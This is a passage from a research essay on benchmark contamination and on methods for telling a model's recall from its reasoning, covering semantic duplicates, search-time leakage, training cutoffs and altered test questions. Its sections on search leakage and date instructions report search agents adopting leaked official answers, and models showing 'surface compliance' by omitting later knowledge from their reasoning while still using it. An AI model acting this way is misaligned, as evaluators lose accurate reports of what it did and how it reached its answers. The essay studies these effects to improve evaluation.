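Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures for duplicates as lower bounds, because the judge missed some and the search covered little of the pre-training data. False alarms, though, would inflate the figures. If a judge wrongly flags just 1% of candidates, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 candidates is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In the human check, the judge flagged none of the CodeForces pairs labelled unrelated or merely related, but 23 pairs in each category are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. The second judge should have removed some false alarms. A more cautious figure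 for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is more secure, since 90% of its problems had a duplicate as their closest match.

People can create semantic duplicates of a test item unintentionally. One exercise in the MBPP coding benchmark is to flatten a nested list, and programmers who have never seen the benchmark often write about that task. Similarly, a journalist who reports on the street-lamp study creates a semantic duplicate of a test item about its finding, perhaps before that item has been written.

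Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The most effective was OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of those from MBPP. The filtering process that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned the data and could have removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch. Still, a developer can filter conscientiously and leave most of the remaining duplicates in place.

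### What training on duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates matter by fine-tuning Olmo 3, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. The researchers made semantic duplicates of MuSR items by keeping the logical structure of each mystery and generating a new story around it.

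They also tested the model on a control benchmark from a similar area. If training on the duplicates had improved the model's general ability, its control score should have risen too.

| Benchmark and score before | Training examples | Score on the half used in training | Score on the other half | Control score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
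| MuSR, 66.0% | Same logic, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Different wording and code | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves while the control score stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization" because the gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. When they trained the model on the most similar non-duplicate passages, its MuSR score barely changed, so sharing a topic with the test items was not enough to produce the gain.

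The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The model had also already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, so what the model learned there was not shallow. Exact copies of MBPP items raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half used in training and 2.4 points on the other half, which suggests the model was recalling particular solutions.

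A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the passages in the most similar 0.1% were semantic duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item. To apply this rate to MuSR, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They trained three models on this mixture and compared them with copies trained on clean data. On the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the mixture, the gain was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

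This rate is probably higher than the natural one, since it comes from easy Python exercises and the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The Olmo 3 result is also the weakest of the three. The gap appeared only late in training, after ten passes through the data, and partly because the clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results don't have this problem, because the clean copies also improved, though less than the contaminated ones.

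The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models, and may respond differently to duplicates. The control benchmarks were also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the MuSR control, where guessing gives about 24%, so a flat score could mean the test was too hard to show an improvement. The ZebraLogic control consists of science questions.

The experiments are also of limited use for telling retrieval from synthesis. The culprit in an unseen mystery was not in the added training data, so the model cannot have retrieved that answer from the data. It more likely applied a method it had learned in training, which is an undemanding kind of synthesis. The experiments therefore show that soft contamination can make a score a poor guide to other tasks, but they don't test how reliably a model recalls a published finding after reading a paraphrase of it.

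### Finding the answer during the test

A finding can also reach a model during the test, if the model can search the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a Scale AI study, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) use the term "search-time contamination" for cases in which a search returns clues to the answer from the test set. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the test from HuggingFace, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 1% from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In one log, an agent found the official answer and adopted it in place of its own.

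When Han and colleagues blocked HuggingFace, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Overall scores fell much less, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA they stayed well above the scores without search. Much of the remaining benefit of search may come from legitimate research, but some could come from copies and discussions of the questions on other sites, which Han and colleagues didn't look for.

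In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six medical benchmarks to study agents that search the web repeatedly and read pages before answering. They distinguished three levels of leakage. At the lowest level, the search results include a web address associated with the benchmark. At the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or specific context, such as the article the question was based on, but not the answer. At the highest, the page contains both the question and the answer. They used a language model to identify cases at the highest level. When checked against human labels on one benchmark, it found 83% of these cases with no false alarms.

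Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, found both the question and its answer for 24% of MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams, compared with 1% to 8% of the other five benchmarks. On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 19% to 79% by the step after it read a leaked answer, although the 19% is artificially low because steps without a tentative answer counted as wrong. Finding only the context did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of only 149 biology and chemistry questions.

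A model can find many leaked answers without its score rising much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. Anthropic reports a similar result in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A team of agents had reached 11 answers through unintended routes such as leaked solutions. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct.

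The case closest to the street-lamp item involves the agent Valyu, which searches curated sources rather than the general web. It had no leaks on the MedQA sample, but its leakage rate on PubMedQA was 78%, because the curated sources include the medical papers whose abstracts PubMedQA's questions come from.

Restricting a search to older pages does not reliably exclude later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tests date filters on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. With the filter set to a date before the outcome, at least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Site owners had updated old pages, sidebars linked to newer stories, and some recorded dates were wrong.

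Tests can add to the material that later agents find. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's observation that some commercial websites automatically create a public page for each search query. An agent's searches on a benchmark question can leave behind pages that record its guesses or how it broke down the problem, and another agent may find them.

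An evaluator can avoid most of this by disconnecting the model from the web, but that does nothing about exposure in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents use search to find answers or only to verify what they already know. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly without search tools. The questions are meant to require a search, so a large share of those answers probably came from training, though some may be inferences.

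### An exposure audit

An evaluator can record how far a finding has spread before testing any model on it. The audit has five steps:

1. Write down the result in one sentence and split the mechanism into its separate links. For the street-lamp study, the links are that (a) white lamps give off more blue light, (b) blue light attracts moths, (c) moths at a lamp don't visit flowers, and (d) the herb has no other pollinator.
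2. List the derivative texts. Search for the content in several wordings as well as for the title and DOI, and include earlier versions such as preprints, theses and conference talks. Record the press release separately, because many news stories may be copies of it.
3. Date each text by when its content first became public. Use an archived copy where possible, since the date on a page may be wrong or belong to an earlier version. These dates are what the evaluator later compares with a model's training cutoff.
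4. Record for each text whether it states the result, the mechanism or both, and which links of the mechanism it includes.
5. If the training data are open, search them with embeddings, have a model judge the closest matches, and check a sample by hand. If the model can search during the test, save its queries and the pages it opened, and add any that contain the finding.

For the invented study, the record might look like this:

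| Text | First public | Result | Links of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | March 2025 | Yes | a, b, c, d |
| Press release | June 2025 | Yes | b |
| Newspaper article | June 2025 | Yes | None |
| Forum thread | June 2025 | Yes | b, c (a reader's guess) |
| Review article | February 2026 | Yes | d |
| Machine-written summary | Unknown, after March 2025 | Yes, for wild plants in general | None |
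| Textbook | September 2026 | Yes | a, b, c, d |

The texts need separate rows because how much a correct account of the moths should count in a model's favour depends on which of them it had seen. The forum thread and the review article together supply only three of the four links in the explanation. A model that had seen only those two could retrieve the result but would still have to assemble the mechanism itself. If it had seen the preprint, it could retrieve both.

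The list will never be complete, because private forums, paywalled books and the synthetic data that developers generate for their own models are mostly out of an evaluator's reach. Even when the training data are open, a search can miss relevant texts. An evaluator who finds no text containing the mechanism should therefore record the model's exposure to it as "unknown" rather than "none". Angulo and colleagues allow the same entry in their form for reporting benchmark scores, and they consider it often the only truthful entry for models with closed training data.

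## Testing for exposure with dates, cutoffs and document tracing

To use the dates in an exposure audit, an evaluator compares them with a model's training cutoff. If a model's training data end in February 2025, it can't have learned the street-lamp result from the preprint, which appeared in March. If that model answers "fall", it must have synthesized the answer, used a shortcut or guessed. A model with a cutoff of December 2025 could have been trained on the preprint, the press release, the newspaper article or the forum thread.

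### The before-and-after test

One way to use dates is to rule out exposure. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, takes every task from a paper that first became public after June 2026, the latest cutoff that developers had stated for any of the tested models. Its makers dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

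The eight models in that test had stated cutoffs ranging from September 2025 to June 2026, so a paper published after one model's cutoff can predate another's. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, therefore filters each pair of model and question separately. It uses the date the question opened, because clues to an outcome can appear before the outcome.

The other way is the before-and-after test, which compares a model's accuracy on questions whose sources appeared before its training cutoff and on questions whose sources appeared after it. If the model is less accurate on the later questions, exposure may have raised its score on the earlier ones.

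Suppose a model saw a share x of the earlier findings, and seeing one raises its chance of a correct answer by r. Let D be the gap in accuracy (after the cutoff minus before) that the model would show without exposure, for instance because the later questions are easier. The expected gap is then G = D − xr. If x is 40% and r is 20 points, exposure lowers the gap by 8 points. But if the later questions are 8 points easier, the gap is zero and the exposure goes unnoticed. The test works only if D is close to zero and the cutoff is right. Even then, it applies to a group of questions and can't show whether the model retrieved a particular answer.

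### Why stated cutoffs are fuzzy

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured when models' knowledge ends. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published from 2021 to 2025, checked them by hand, and kept 1,713 with hard-to-predict answers, about seven per week. A typical question is on what date the actor Adan Canto died. The model that drafted the questions also scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answers, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score dropped abruptly.

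| Model | Stated cutoff | Abrupt drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Several models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may correspond to different stages of training. However, at least 11 models from nine developers had their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many developers finished a training stage in the same week. The questions may get harder at that point, or the web data that developers have in common may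 contain less about later events.

Refusals can also make the measured date too early. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95.1% of the questions about events after its last drop, but a model trained to decline questions about recent events may still have learned about them.

The result also depends on the type of fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests models for use in financial forecasting, finds that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B falls to chance after mid-2021, but that it does well on the news questions until early 2023. A model might therefore answer correctly about a finding that newspapers covered widely but not about an obscure one from the same month.

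Asking the model doesn't settle whether it saw a fact in training. GPT-OSS-120B gave its own cutoff as September 2021, two years before its measured drop. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 answered 76% of the factual questions correctly but claimed to know only 38%. On the questions it claimed not to know, it was right 75% of the time for facts within its measured knowledge window and 33% for later facts.

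These errors affect the two uses of dates differently. In a before-and-after test, a cutoff that is too late puts questions the model never saw into the "before" group, which makes any drop look smaller. To rule out exposure, an evaluator needs the latest possible date of any training text. A low average score on recent news can't establish that date, because the training data may still include a single more recent paper. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the release date is a firm upper limit for a model with downloadable weights. It is less reliable for a model available only through the developer's servers.

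### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

It takes time for enough new findings to accumulate after a model's release, so evaluators sometimes set an imaginary date and tell the model to use only what people knew by then. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One task used about 300 unpredictable events, such as disasters and election results. The researchers first checked which events each model could date correctly under normal conditions. They then told the model that it was a week, a month or a year before the event, and counted a correct date as a leak. These are the leakage rates when the prompt explicitly prohibited later information:

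| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

Having the model check its answer for later knowledge and redo it if necessary reduced Gemini's leakage rates to between 4% and 20%, but GPT-4o still leaked 34.1% of the time at one week. In another task, the models had to list notable computer science papers published before a given date, and none of the five prompting methods brought any model's leakage rate below 38%.

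Some of these leaks may come from the design of the tasks. A question about the exact date of a shipwreck implies that the ship has sunk, so a model can comply only by refusing to answer. Avoiding leaks can also make the answer much worse. When the researchers asked for share prices a year ahead, the explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's leaks from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' rose from $72 to $491.

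The models in that study are old, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date reduced its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) calls this "surface compliance", where a model leaves later facts out of its reasoning but its forecasts still reflect them. According to *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), such instructions work when a question asks directly for the later fact, but much less well when that fact is only causally related to the question.

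Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, instead train a model to use only evidence available by a given date. The training first drives claims about later events to zero and only then rewards good predictions. They argue that erasing facts from the model wouldn't work, because the same fact is legitimate evidence for one date and a violation for another. But the trained model might still use later events without mentioning them.

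Surface compliance makes synthesis harder to tell from retrieval than an open leak does. A model told that it is January 2025 could choose "fall" because it had read about the street-lamp study in the newspaper, yet omit the study and write a plausible account of moths instead. *BioStudyBench* cites the failure of such instructions as its reason for using papers published after the model's training cutoff.

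### What else changes with the date

Questions from before and after a cutoff often differ in more than their dates. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compares Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News threads from early 2026. Models did no better on the older threads, but discussions on the two sites differ so much that this is weak evidence against memorisation.

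Small samples are another problem. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 77.8% on questions from after its cutoff and 59.3% on earlier ones, but it had only three later questions. If accuracy is near 50%, a comparison of 100 questions with 100 others has a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions in each group.

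Scores can also drop after a cutoff for reasons other than contamination. *LiveMedBench* (2026) finds that 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, and the largest drop was 3.99%. It attributes this partly to contamination and partly to outdated knowledge, since a model can't apply a treatment guideline that didn't exist when its training ended.

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to predict research ideas. At least one of its five predictions matched a subsequent paper in 74.4% of the earlier periods and 72.8% of the later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to +8.5 points. Li and colleagues do not treat 8.5 points as an upper limit on the effect of exposure, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

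An evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing tasks from different dates at the same level of difficulty. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, gave AI agents research questions from 30 published studies of language models and had them design and run experiments to rediscover the findings. The researchers rated each task from 1 to 3 on how many stages it involved, how carefully it had to control for other causes, and how complex the analysis was, then used the total to classify it as easy, medium or hard. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both wrong claims and missed findings. The number of tasks is in brackets.

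| Model running the agent | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

GPT-5's average falls from about 44 on its earlier tasks to about 30 on its later ones, partly because six of the 18 earlier tasks were easy, compared with one of the 12 later tasks. Weighting the difference at each difficulty level by the number of tasks at that level leaves a drop of about 7 points, which comes from the medium tasks. When Wang and colleagues added ten tasks from other fields, the drop on medium tasks shrank from 21 points to 7. The same weighting gives no drop for o4-mini on the original 30 tasks.

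Wang and colleagues see no sign of strong contamination but acknowledge that their groups are too small to rule it out. They also argue that an agent that has seen a paper still has to write working code and draw its conclusions from the output. This makes recall less useful, but an agent that remembers the paper's finding could still choose an experiment likely to produce it.

An answer's close resemblance to its source can be stronger evidence of recall than its correctness. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tests Gemini 3 Pro on repairing crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On bugs that developers had fixed before the model's cutoff, its score for resolving crashes was 6.85% higher than on later bugs, but its score for producing nearly the same patch as the developers was 22.73% higher. Recall would explain why the second difference is larger, though the later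 bugs also came partly from different areas of the kernel.

### How rewriting a question removes the drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, showed that the result of a before-and-after test can depend on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and used o4-mini to turn theorems from them into questions with a single definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. They removed 47 faulty questions by hand, leaving 1,643 questions based on 1,098 papers. They tested two models with different cutoffs from each of four developers.

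| Model | Cutoff used | Change after cutoff, mathematics | Change after cutoff, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
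| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |

Accuracy rose after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.19 percentage points (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). This interval is probably too narrow, because Zhang and colleagues treat the 16 comparisons as independent although all the models answered the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions from 2025 would raise every model's later score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later questions may be easier because the number of papers is growing quickly and more of the recent ones may contain trivial results.

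The cutoffs may also have been too late. LLMLagBench covers five of these eight models, and for four of those five the last measured drop comes two to seven months before the cutoff Zhang and colleagues used. Some of the "before" questions may therefore come from papers the models had little exposure to in training.

Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract. They tested three of the models on 400 of the papers. A language model graded the answers, and accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout. With 2,000 blanks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Three other models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier benchmark called RealMath.

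The next experiment used LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier work had found a clear drop in performance for problems published after a model's training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems so that the same algorithm still solved them. For example, a task about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became a task about two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown the drop on the original problems but showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones.

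Results were less consistent for multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia. Rewording the questions but not the answer options changed the gap from −2.65 to −0.62 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from −1.04 to +2.81 for GPT-4. Most of the drop remained for GPT-4o-mini, where the gap went from −7.59 to −4.99.

### Tracing answers to training documents

If the training data are open, an evaluator can also look for the documents that contributed to an answer. The most direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes, but this is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect instead:

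influence of document z ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. Moving the weights in the direction ∇f(θ) makes the answer more likely. Moving them in the direction ∇L(z, θ) makes the model worse at predicting the document, so training on the document moves them the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The matrix G describes how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. A document therefore has a high influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity.

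Zhang and colleagues applied this to the open model Olmo 2 7B and 40 papers known to be in its training data. They wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one rewritten question per paper, then ranked a sample of 10,000 documents that included the 40 papers.

| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Among the top three | 100% | 25% |

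This fits the idea that rewriting weakens the link between a question and its source. But a fill-in-the-blank question consists almost entirely of sentences from the paper, so the two directions would probably be similar even if the model had not recalled anything. Papers from outside the training data would have made a useful control. The 17.5% is also far above the 0.01% expected from a random ranking, so some rewritten questions were still closely linked to their papers. A low rank doesn't rule out retrieval, because the model could have learned the finding from a summary outside the sample.

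Earlier work by Ruis and colleagues, from November 2024, helps explain the contrast between the two question types. The documents they ranked as most influential often contained the answers to factual questions but almost never those to simple mathematical ones. Factual answers drew mainly on Wikipedia and trivia, and reasoning answers on mathematics, code, research papers and Stack Exchange. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers, and the total influence varied less from question to question. A fill-in-the-blank question resembles their factual questions, while a five-step question is closer to their mathematical ones.

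Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it, which lowered accuracy more than removing random documents. The study's main weakness is that they examined only a sample of the pre-training data. The models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample, in which case their reasoning would be closer to retrieval than it appears. The researchers consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the sample contained many of the intermediate answers and these had little influence. They also left out the effect of fine-tuning data.

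Most developers don't publish their training data, but a model's output sometimes reveals what was in it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with instructions that mention no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. While solving 63 tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A few such cases could be good guesses, since harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges, but guessing wouldn't easily explain the difference between the two models.

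### Two readings of a missing drop

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a benchmark is uncontaminated just because scores don't drop. Their result has two possible interpretations, which have different consequences for anyone using the scores.

Rewriting questions may make recall harder to detect. The models may have learned the findings and still retrieve some of them, but less often when a question is reworded, so the remaining benefit is too small to distinguish from differences in difficulty. Some correct answers to earlier questions would then be retrieved even though comparing accuracy by date doesn't reveal it. The LiveCodeBench experiment offers some support, because the rewritten problems needed the same algorithms and the drop in accuracy from earlier to later problems still disappeared, which suggests that the original wording had been triggering recall. Confirming this would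 require checking that rewriting lowered accuracy on the earlier problems, since the gap would also close if rewriting had made the later problems easier.

Alternatively, exposure may not have helped on those questions. A model trained on a paper may retain its subject but not the exact bound in one of its theorems, or may retain the theorem and still need several steps to apply it. The models answered only 14% to 50% of the questions correctly, so they clearly weren't reproducing memorized answers to most of them. Zhang and colleagues inspected 500 wrong answers and found that 51% misused a theory or formula, 42% misread the problem and 7% contained a calculation error. Those look like failed derivations, though they are little evidence of how the models reached their correct answers.

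Controlling exposure would be the cleanest way to decide between the readings. Researchers could train two copies of an open model, one with the papers and one without, and test both on the same rewritten questions. If the exposed copy did better, recall was helping and the before-and-after test had missed it. If the copies did equally well, exposure didn't help. Researchers should also include fill-in-the-blank questions, because if the exposed copy did no better on those either, it may not have learned the papers. The result could vary with the type of question, as it did when Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on semantic duplicates.

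Few evaluators can train a frontier model twice, but they can compare two finished models with different cutoffs on the same questions. Suppose the later model scores 60% on questions from between the two cutoffs and 55% on questions from after both, while the earlier model scores 45% and 46%. The later model scores 5 points lower on the newest questions and the earlier model scores 1 point higher, so the estimated effect of exposure is 6 points. This method cancels out differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions, as long as those differences affect both models equally.

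A third option is to test recall directly, one finding at a time. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models to estimate risks, had models estimate how often various AI agents succeed at Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. To check whether the models were remembering published results, it also asked for each success rate without giving any background. The average error was then 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the full procedure, so plain recall could not explain the good estimates.

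For the theorem questions, an evaluator could give the model each paper's title and ask it to state the theorem, then compare its accuracy on the rewritten questions for theorems it could state and theorems it couldn't. Higher accuracy for the theorems it could state would suggest that recall was helping. But simple theorems are easier both to remember and to derive, so the evaluator should also give the same questions to a model with an earlier cutoff. If the gap between the same two groups is just as large for that model, recall probably isn't the cause.

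## Changing the question to separate recall from reasoning

To find out how a model reached a particular answer, an evaluator can change the question and see whether the answer changes with it. Comparing scores by date can't settle this for any one answer. A variant is a test question altered so that a model relying on recall should give a different answer from one that reasons, or at least have different accuracy.

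### Two kinds of edit

An evaluator can reword a question without changing its meaning, or change one of its conditions so that a different answer becomes correct.

| Edit | If the model works out the answer | If the model recalls the answer |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | It is as accurate as before | It is less accurate, provided that its recall depends on the wording |
| New condition, different correct answer | It gives the new answer | It repeats the old answer |

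Rewording a question is a reasonable way to check whether a model has memorised the test items themselves, but it is a much weaker test once paraphrases are in the training data. A model that learned the street-lamp result from the newspaper article never relied on the wording of the test item, so it can answer a reworded item equally well by retrieval.

Changing the question so that it has a different correct answer avoids this problem. The training data may state the original finding in many ways, but they all lead to the old answer. A model relying on recall should also give this particular wrong answer, which is more informative than a lower score because accuracy can fall for many reasons. A model that keeps giving the old answer has evidently not taken the new condition into account.

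### Rewording benchmark questions

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested the effect of rewording 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-4o wrote two variants of each question. One used entirely different words, and the other described the main person or thing indirectly instead of naming it.

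| Model | Original | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the reworded questions and 7.0 points on the indirect ones. Llama and Qwen lost about 14 points on both, as we would expect if they had partly relied on familiar wording.

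The rest of the data are harder to interpret. GPT-4o did almost 9 points better on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or marked its answers. The indirect questions also add a step, because the model first has to identify what they are about. The paper's results by subject average to an 11.5-point drop on the indirect questions instead of 7.0. Since the subjects had about the same number of questions, at least one set of figures must be wrong.

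Reddy M and Karmakar point out that accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and that they had found many MMLU questions in these areas online. But the share of questions found online was highest in science and mathematics subjects, and accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points. The study is therefore mild evidence that some models depend on wording.

### Changing the correct answer

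Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three small reasoning models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each model, they selected problems it had solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning. They then made both kinds of edit to these problems, either paraphrasing the problem or changing a single number so that the original answer would be wrong.

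These are the English results for the largest model, which has 32 billion weights. It again had ten attempts at each problem.

| Edit and measure | Without a reasoning trace | With a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: correct answer | 81% | 99% |
| One number changed: old answer | 32% | 20% |

A problem was included if the model solved it at least once in ten attempts, so the model would probably have missed some of the originals on a second try. The 81% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the paraphrases disrupted recall.

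The rates at which the model gave the old answer are too high, because about 10% of the edits did not change the correct answer. If the model solved nearly all of those problems when it wrote a trace, they account for about 10 points of the 20% rate. The other 10 points come from the 90% of edits that worked, which gives a corrected rate of about 11%. The same correction reduces the 32% rate without a trace to about 27%. Some of the remaining matches could be coincidences, since the model had ten attempts per problem. Even so, it gave the old answer more often when it had no room to write out its steps, so the same model may retrieve under some test conditions and calculate under others.

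*The Riddle Riddle* edits 30 riddles so that their answers change. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so Sunday can simply be the day he arrived. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 97.7% of the original riddles and 34.6% of the altered ones. Across the nine models tested, 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick.

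The models that could recite more of the original riddles almost word for word also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (where 1 means identical rankings). This alone is weak evidence that the models solved the riddles by recall, since a more capable model might both remember more text and be better at riddles.

A comparison of individual riddles is more convincing. When a model's reproduction of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the original text, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower, whereas greater general ability should have raised both.

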